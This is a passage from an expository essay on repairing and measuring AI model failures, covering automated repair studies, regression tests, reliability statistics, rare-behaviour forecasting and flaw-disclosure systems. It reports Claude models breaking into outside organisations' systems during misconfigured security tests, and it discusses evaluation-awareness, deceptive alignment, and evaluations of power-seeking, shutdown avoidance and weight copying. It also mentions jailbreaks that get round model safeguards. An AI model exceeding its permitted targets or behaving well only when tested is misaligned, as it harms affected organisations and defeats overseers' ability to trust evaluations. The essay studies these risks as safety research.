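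Chen and colleagues did try new variants. For each behaviour, they kept hidden from the agents one benchmark that tested the same weakness in a different setting, such as a new type of disguise for harmful requests. The top-ranked method improved the hidden score for all ten behaviours. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents new scenarios and holds a conversation of up to five turns with the model under test. The repaired models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison. The methods also worked when used to train models up to 4.7 times as large. Each larger model needed its own training, so this result concerns the training method rather than a particular repaired model.

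The variety of the benchmarks seems to have mattered, since the improvement did not carry over to other tests when agents worked with only one. This fits what happened with KataGo, where the additional training positions all showed versions of the same few attacks.

The size of the improvement varied. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while ideas from human researchers closed 20 percent. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap. "Mitigated" therefore means that a behaviour became less common, but the models still failed in some tests.

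The study also leaves out the conditions that caused the most trouble in the other cases. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against the repaired KataGo, but none of this study's three checks on new variants used an attacker trained against the repaired model. Petri's scenarios are new and adversarial, but a five-turn conversation is a much shorter search than weeks of training. The behaviours the study targeted were also common to begin with. Ziegler's first filter already caught more than 99.9 percent of injuries in ordinary snippets, whereas Chen and colleagues chose only benchmarks on which the original model scored below 90 percent. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

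The repairs probably also made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic claims in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten repairs, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell.

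In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's usual training for good behaviour. After about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65 percent on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Here the agent used Petri's scores to guide its work, so the result is weaker evidence about new variants than the earlier Petri tests. The researchers did not check whether any of their repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo after a repair.

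### Testing for a whole class of failures

The regression test for `is_leap(2100)` checks only one input, but a tester can easily cover every year by comparing the function's results with the calendar for 400 consecutive years. This works because the correctly repaired function uses only the remainders after dividing the year by 4, 100 and 400, which repeat every 400 years. The tester has to read the code to know this, because the test results alone wouldn't rule out a special case for the year 5000.

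Trained systems need regression tests too, because any later update may bring back an old failure. In 2026, after Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic added evaluations for this behaviour to its pre-release checks. One is a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond its permitted targets. Such a test would probably catch the same behaviour if it returned in similar conditions. But Anthropic still finds it difficult to identify the most worrying behaviours before release.

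Training on a failure also makes it less useful as a test, because a network can memorise the right response to one example and still fail on similar ones. Engineers need to test the repair on known failures that they left out of it, or on new ones. Even then, examples from a single source may share some accidental feature. When Yang and colleagues reworded the questions, for example, the success rate of ROME's edits to Llama 2 fell from 59 to 41 percent.

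A guarantee is possible if someone can define the class exactly. The rule about passing protects KataGo in every position, because a program can work out which territory is secure. For the small ACAS Xu networks, a solver could prove that no input in a defined region gave the wrong advice. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an injury in a story or a lie in a conversation. A simple proxy can be misleading. For example, a search for "goblin" would miss the problem if OpenAI's model had switched to another catchphrase.

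Without a definition of the class of failures, the strongest available test is to have people or programs that can adapt to the repair search for failures again. They should have at least as much time and access as those who found the original failures, and some should use different methods. If they need far longer than before, the repair has probably removed a good part of the class. If they find nothing, any remaining failures are at least hard to find by those methods. This takes more work than a regression test, and engineers would have to repeat it after every substantial retraining.

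Chen and colleagues suggest automating part of the work with a tool that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and generates a realistic evaluation that reliably brings out the same behaviour. The tool or its user would still have to identify what the examples have in common. A model that lies in a conversation might be giving way under pressure, or it might be following a user's instruction to lie. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate mechanisms and warn that a repair for one may not work for the other.

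## Measuring failures too rare to appear in tests

Even if testers find no failures in a repaired model, its developers don't know how often it will fail once millions of people use it. The tests put an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is often too high to be reassuring.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of users' requests, and its developers test *n* requests chosen at random. The probability that every test passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

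(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives these limits for a model that then handles 100 million requests:

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Upper limit on failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
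| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

If a model passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model that passed 10,000 tests may never fail, but at that confidence level the tests can't rule out 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The limit assumes that the judge detects every failure in the tests. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

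A long run without failures is evidence only about the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the only way to gain high confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time without a failure. Retraining a model can change all its weights, so developers have at least as much reason to restart the test after retraining.

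### A million years of testing

Engineers of life-critical software faced this problem long before ChatGPT existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for a failure.

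Littlewood and Strigini show why aviation authorities might want a requirement this strict. If a system fails catastrophically once per billion hours on average, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each carry it has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft carries several systems of this kind, so the fleet's total risk is higher.

Butler and Finelli found no shortcut that worked. One was to extrapolate from the record of repairs. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after one repair to 0.08 percent after six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

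Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong on one input in a million and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Testing can easily miss how often versions fail together. If two versions would fail together once in several billion hours under independence, but actually do so once in ten million, a century of testing will still probably show no joint failure.

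A developer who places an AI filter behind a chatbot can make the same mistake. If each misses one harmful request in a thousand, the pair misses one in a million only if the requests the chatbot misses are no more likely than other harmful requests to get past the filter.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than in real use. A system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Chatbot developers can also run many tests at once, but Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A person checking 300 million answers at one minute each would need about 570 years without a break. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000 would raise 30,000 false alarms.

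According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category of software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Evidence other than tests

Written software can offer other evidence. Reviewers can read the design and the code, and mathematicians can prove that a program meets its specification. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that engineers have to plan for this from the start, because proof is practical only if the design suits it, and accurate reliability analysis only if few components interact and they do so in simple ways.

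Trained models are harder to review, verify and divide into simple parts than written software. Reviewers can examine a model's training code, some of its data and its rewards, but they can't read its behaviour from the weights. Solvers can verify properties of the small ACAS Xu networks but not of a chatbot. No one divided the learned function into a few parts with simple connections, although engineers can put simple written code around the model, such as KataGo's rule about passing.

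Littlewood and Strigini concluded that, even for software written by hand, testing, analysis and good engineering practice together could not confirm the highest levels of reliability in complex programs. Developers of trained models are in a weaker position and have to learn more from their tests.

### Forecasting from near misses

Unlike most programs, a language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so a test that it passes can still show how close it came to failing. Two models may both refuse a harmful request, even though one has a 1 percent chance of complying on the next attempt and the other has a chance of one in a billion.

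Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for forecasting rare behaviours in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Developers can estimate it by asking the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. For one specific answer, they can calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities in a single pass through the network.

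Most queries have very low elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. As the number of queries grows, the highest value among them tends to rise. Suppose tests show the first two rows of this table:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (10^−2.7) |
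| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (10^−1.8) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (10^−1.2) |

Between 100 and 1,000 queries, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The remaining rows follow from the method's assumption that each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by another third. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Jones and colleagues use.

In practice, they convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises. For high scores, they assume that the share *S* of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

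ln S = aψ + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in *n* exceeds has S = 1/n, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the forecast probability is p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))). In the invented example, *a* is about −5.7 and *b* about −19.5.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these maximums approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and justify the choice mainly with experiments.

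### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured how likely four models (two versions of Claude and their base models) were to give a specific harmful answer or its key word. They made forecasts by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then checked the forecasts against much larger sets. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

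Converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale, the typical forecast was wrong by these factors:

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 240 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

The last row matters because many small risks can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

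Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so the other 28 percent must have missed by an average factor of more than 2,000. In most of these misses, both the forecast and the true value were probably tiny, because the average absolute error was under 2 percentage points. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

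Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they lead developers to think a system is safer than it is. Fitting a line through the highest scores underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, and fitting a bell curve did so 72 percent of the time.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the answers contained useful information. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability, meaning the highest chance that any one query would produce such an answer. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.5. When the highest probability was below one half in the test set but above one half in the larger set, the forecast predicted that rise 75 percent of the time.

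The method also worked without hostile users. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open conversation.

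These forecasts are more informative than the rule of three, which after 900 clean tests would still allow up to 300 failures in 90,000 uses. But the rule requires no assumption about how elicitation probabilities are distributed, while the forecasts depend on a line fitted to ten points. Jones and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the forecasts.

The line could also miss a failure that occurs only with an unusual kind of request. If one in 500,000 conversations contains such a request, a test set of 1,000 queries has only a 0.2 percent chance of including one. Without one, the ten highest scores would all come from other queries and might show no sign of the failure. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme cases.

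Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to about a thousand times as large as the test set. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, which would extend the line only slightly on a logarithmic scale. That is plausible, but Butler and Finelli had reason to distrust such extrapolation, because a model that fits at ordinary failure rates may be wrong at very low ones. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, the forecasts tended to overestimate the risk, by larger amounts for larger extrapolations.

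### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the narrower problem of estimating how often a model will choose one particular token when given random English words or fragments of Python code. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so all the randomness comes from the input.

The researchers used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to the computing power needed for 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

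*Importance sampling* is a family of methods that make a rare output more common, then correct the estimate to account for the change. Suppose a model fails half the time when the input contains a certain word, and that word appears in one input in a million. A researcher could generate inputs that contain the word half the time, so that a quarter of the runs fail. The word is now 500,000 times as common as normal, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 0.25/500,000, or one in two million, which matches the true rate.

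The researcher has to know roughly which inputs cause failures. If a second word also causes failures and the new inputs never include it, the estimate will leave those failures out. Wu and Hilton searched for such inputs by calculating which changes to the input would make the chosen token more likely. Treating each position separately worked better on the smaller models, while changing the input step by step worked better on the larger ones. The step-by-step method can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

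The other family, *activation extrapolation*, records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often more extreme activity would occur, without looking for an input that produces the rare output. The better of the two methods splits the activity into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine each first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If an output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the method estimates that the output occurs once in 100 million. As with the voting programs, the estimate will be wrong if the two parts tend to be unusual together.

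Both families did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation could prove useful, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output. They give the example of a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. Finding a text that produces a given number is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that number is easy, since all the numbers are about equally likely.

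### Newer estimators

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question how reliable Wu and Hilton's ranking of the methods is. Importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens an estimated probability of zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula can't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates, but they chose the adjustment using the true probabilities, which a developer working with a real model wouldn't have.

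Parulekar and Liu propose a score that accepts zeros and a new estimator that approaches a rare event in stages. If one pattern of activity in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on for eight stages, the final event has a probability of one in 100 million. Researchers never have to directly estimate a probability smaller than one in ten. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, the new estimator beat the earlier methods on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's activation method did better than the new estimator because it tends to overestimate. A developer who most fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the activation method, even though it is less accurate.

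*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a full-sized model gives a harmful answer. The researchers push the model's internal activity towards unsafe answers, sample 1,000 answers to each query from this altered version, and correct the estimate for the change. This produced smaller errors than plain sampling, and the improvement was largest for the rarest behaviours. Such a method could use less computation to supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need.

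The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which alters the model by changing its weights, warns that an estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures, even if it fails very often overall. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, and periodically shifts effort to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour.

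A more ambitious aim is to calculate a failure rate from the weights, without running the model on samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, reports a method that beat sampling on simple networks with random weights. The result doesn't yet extend to trained language models, because training gives weights a structure that random ones lack.

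### When use differs from testing

All these estimates apply only to a particular mix of inputs. A self-driving car tested only in July, for example, would meet few school buses, so its measured failure rate might not hold during the school year. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about written software: the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. In 1993, nobody could use test results from one setting to predict a program's reliability in another.

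Even a very large test can give the wrong failure rate if the mix of requests later changes. Suppose a model fails half the time on one kind of request, which makes up one in a million test queries. These requests then cause one failure per two million queries. If users share the request as a trick and it comes to make up one query in a thousand, the rate rises to one in 2,000, although the model's weights haven't changed. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of queries and left such changes for later research. They suggest drawing test queries from past use and updating the forecasts while the model is in use, which would help with gradual changes but less with people who adapt their requests to the model.

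The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. If developers write 100 requests and reword each one 100 times, they have 10,000 tests but may learn little more than they would from 100 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate could then be close to 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

In use, failures may come in clusters. An expected total of 30,000 failures could be spread over a year or occur in one afternoon, after someone publishes a prompt that triggers them. One failure can also cause others. Butler and Finelli note that a fault may corrupt a program's internal state and so affect later outputs, much as one long break in a Claude Code session impaired every later turn. An agent that works for hours has many opportunities to build on an early mistake, so its developers can't treat each step as an independent trial.

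Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. GPT-6.2 Astra shows signs of recognising evaluations, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that it behaves differently in them. Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues that it is in training and behaves well only then. They raise it as a possibility and don't report an example. Running more of the usual tests wouldn't reveal such a model, because it would pass them all.

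One proposal is to generate inputs from a distribution so broad that it gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in use. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without guessing which input would cause it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not produce one by accident. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it might still fail if the model misbehaved only on seeing a password that nobody could guess. Methods that don't need to find the input are attractive for this reason, but Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, have tested them only for the choice of a single token in models with up to four layers.

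## Reporting flaws and deciding which to accept

Users and outside researchers find many failures that a company's own tests miss. Complaints led Anthropic to the faults in Claude, and cameras on school buses recorded violations by Waymo's cars. But someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell, and reporting it doesn't ensure a repair. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes two common outcomes: the finder emails the developer and hears nothing more, or shames the company on social media.

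In March 2025, 34 authors proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on the one the software industry uses for security holes. Two of them summarised the proposal in a post, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025).

### What the proposal borrows and changes

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a researcher who finds a security hole tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before telling the public. The practice is about 30 years old and helps researchers show good faith and avoid legal trouble (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

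The proposal adds a standard report form with fields for the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. Companies would also offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter people from looking for flaws.

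A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw later. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how tags could direct the reports. Meta, for example, might subscribe to all reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

Companies that pay outsiders for reports on AI systems often limit the payments to security holes, but Longpre and Appel also want reports on safety problems such as bad mental health advice. A researcher can usually prove that a security hole exists by breaking in once. For a report on a model's answers, they recommend stating how often the bad answer appears, because a single one may be a rare accident.

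### One flaw in many models

Security researchers record known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called CVE, which the American non-profit MITRE manages. Each entry has a number, and linked records identify the affected products, the type of weakness and its severity. A company can look up the software it uses to see whether any of it needs a fix.

Public flaw reporting works less well for chatbots than for ordinary software. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, so users can't see which version they are using, and once the developer has repaired a flaw, nobody outside can reproduce it. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues found only two entries for machine learning systems in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, excluding ordinary bugs in the software libraries those systems use. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, a coordination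 centre published a notice, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on other models with similar training data or a similar design. Ordinary programs share faults too, often because they contain the same library, but the library's maintainers can repair it once and release a new version for everyone to install. Two models with the same flaw may have no component in common, so each developer has to find and test its own repair. An entry marked "fixed" for one model would be little evidence that the others had been fixed, and publishing the details then could put the other models' users at risk.

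### What exists in late 2026

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most identified the model only by name. Developers said they also needed to know the version and whether the person had used the model on its website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product.

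The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Their own tool, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can prepare one report for many recipients. In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was still a demonstration then, and delivered reports to only a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

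Legal reporting duties are narrower. They apply to companies and mainly cover serious incidents, which have already happened, rather than flaws that may not yet have harmed anyone. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, though the EU is phasing in its rules for these systems. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

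California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. A researcher's discovery of a jailbreak or a chatbot's habit of flattering its users would rarely trigger either duty.

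### What developers record

Developers of open-source software record bugs on public sites such as GitHub, and researchers have used these records to study how machine learning systems fail. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, started with about 448,000 GitHub projects that used one of three popular machine learning libraries. Automatic filters and a manual check of 300 projects left 40 working systems, including a speech recogniser and a program that swaps faces in videos. The researchers then examined a sample of 386 closed bug reports and accepted code changes:

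| Type of report | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bug affecting a machine learning component | 109 | 28 |
| Other bug | 119 | 31 |
| Not a real bug | 158 | 41 |

Machine learning components accounted for 48 percent of the real bugs. About half of these made the program crash, and 39 percent made it work incorrectly. Fixing them took more rounds of changes, more changed lines and more people than fixing other bugs, although most of these differences were small.

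The "not a real bug" group included users' questions and mistakes, but also reports that developers closed without a fix or could not reproduce. A rare failure of a trained model could easily end up there. In an earlier study, *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues could reproduce only about 5 percent of the GitHub bugs they reviewed and 3 percent of those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

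In *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems*, Jahan, Shah and Rahman (2024) compared 2,365 bugs from systems that use neural networks with 2,913 from traditional software. They classed 40 percent of the bugs in the neural network systems as *extrinsic*, meaning that the cause lay outside the project's own code, almost four times the share in traditional software. Only about 18 percent of the bugs involving graphics chips originated in the source code.

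The researchers also tested four tools that read a bug report and rank the files most likely to contain the fault. The best tool put a faulty file first for 62 percent of the traditional bugs, but for only 47 percent of those in neural network systems. The reports may be part of the difficulty. According to a post on Dalhousie University's blog, 83 percent of bug reports for AI systems contain code snippets, which can't show how a model was behaving or what happened during its training.

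Even so, the causes that this study places "outside the code" are rarely in the weights. Jahan and colleagues looked for causes in the operating environment, third-party libraries and changed requirements. One of their examples of a "model bug" is a program that turned "BART is a seq2seq model" into "BART is a seqseq model". The mistake was in the code that splits text into tokens, and a programmer could correct it there.

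Both Morovati studies likewise cover only faults in program code. Engineers can learn a good deal from such records about crashes and incompatible software, but little about models that run correctly and give bad answers. Claude Code's caching bug would fit easily into Morovati's sample, but ChatGPT's goblins would not, because the training code behind them worked as written.

### Whether a wrong answer is a bug

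A company that receives a report has to decide whether the behaviour is a defect. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that developers could avoid blame by treating bugs as a natural hazard of programming. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because some errors do follow from its statistical nature.

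They imagine a skin cancer detection system with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. If it reaches that accuracy in use, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as an expected error. If it does much worse, the developers can call the shortfall a bug and avoid admitting that they were negligent or that the model performed poorly on new patients, so nobody is held responsible for the harm in either case.

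Cooper and colleagues add that errors that once seemed unavoidable can come to look careless as debugging tools and professional norms improve. A company that releases a chatbot today without testing it for sycophancy has a weaker excuse than OpenAI had in April 2025.

Others reply that a statistical system can't be right every time, so a single wrong answer isn't evidence of a defect. At 94 percent accuracy, the skin cancer system would make about 60 errors in 1,000 cases. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 75, so 100 errors would be good evidence that the system was less accurate than claimed.

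Cattell and colleagues make a similar point about spam filters. A report of one misfiled message gives engineers little to act on, and even thousands of such reports may require nothing beyond the next scheduled retraining. A report showing an easy way to get messages past the filter is much more useful. But they also accept that some failures are unacceptable even once, and that developers must judge case by case where other failures fall between these extremes.

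The reply is correct about what one error can prove, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Somebody decided that 94 percent accuracy was good enough, and accuracy may be much lower for some groups of patients. Developers can be held accountable for that decision if they state in advance which errors they will accept and why. Otherwise, they can answer any complaint by saying that the error was expected.

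Outsiders also need a way to challenge the decision. Cattell and colleagues warn that a company might reject a valid report by citing statistics that nobody else can check to claim that the system is working within its limits. They propose that developers publish each model's purpose and limits, and that an independent panel settle disputes.

### An example of an acceptance rule

Suppose a company's chatbot gives 100 million answers a month. The company gives each kind of failure a severity score and calculates

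expected harm = number of answers × failure rate × severity

It repairs any flaw with an expected harm of more than 1 million points a month. With invented numbers, the rule gives these decisions:

| Flaw | Failure rate | Severity (points) | Failures a month | Expected harm (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant mention of a goblin | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | accept |
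| Wrong deadline for a refund | 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 2 million | repair |
| Dangerous dose of a medicine | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 10 | 10 million | repair |

The company accepts the most common failure but has to repair the rarest one, the dosage flaw. If it can't, it can block questions about doses or withhold the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

An outside researcher who reports a flaw can measure how often the system fails on one kind of question, but only the company that runs the system knows how often users ask that kind of question. The overall failure rate depends on both. Suppose a researcher asks one kind of question about medicines 200 times and the system recommends a dangerous dose 12 times, a rate of 6 percent. If one in 600,000 of all questions is of this kind, this flaw affects 1 in 10 million questions overall.

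The number of uses can change the decision. In a trial with 1 million answers a month, all three flaws would pass, so the company would have to apply the rule again before expanding the service. A limit on the failure rate alone, such as a comparison with human drivers, would give the same result for the trial and the full service, even though the full service would do 100 times as much harm.

A drawback of the rule is that the company would knowingly accept about a 10 percent chance of at least one dangerous dose in each month of the trial. It could add a rule that it will never accept a known flaw that might kill someone, however low the expected harm. People could also dispute the severity scores, which equate a million stray goblins with one dangerous dose.

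After a repair, the company has to show that the dosage flaw is within the limit, which for the full service is one dangerous dose a month, or 1 in 100 million answers. By the rule of three, showing this with ordinary questions would take 300 million tests without a failure. If the company tested only the kind of question that the researcher reported, 500 tests without a failure would be enough, because those questions are so rare that the model could fail on 0.6 percent of them and still meet the limit. But those 500 tests would not show whether the repair had made the model give dangerous doses in answer to other questions.
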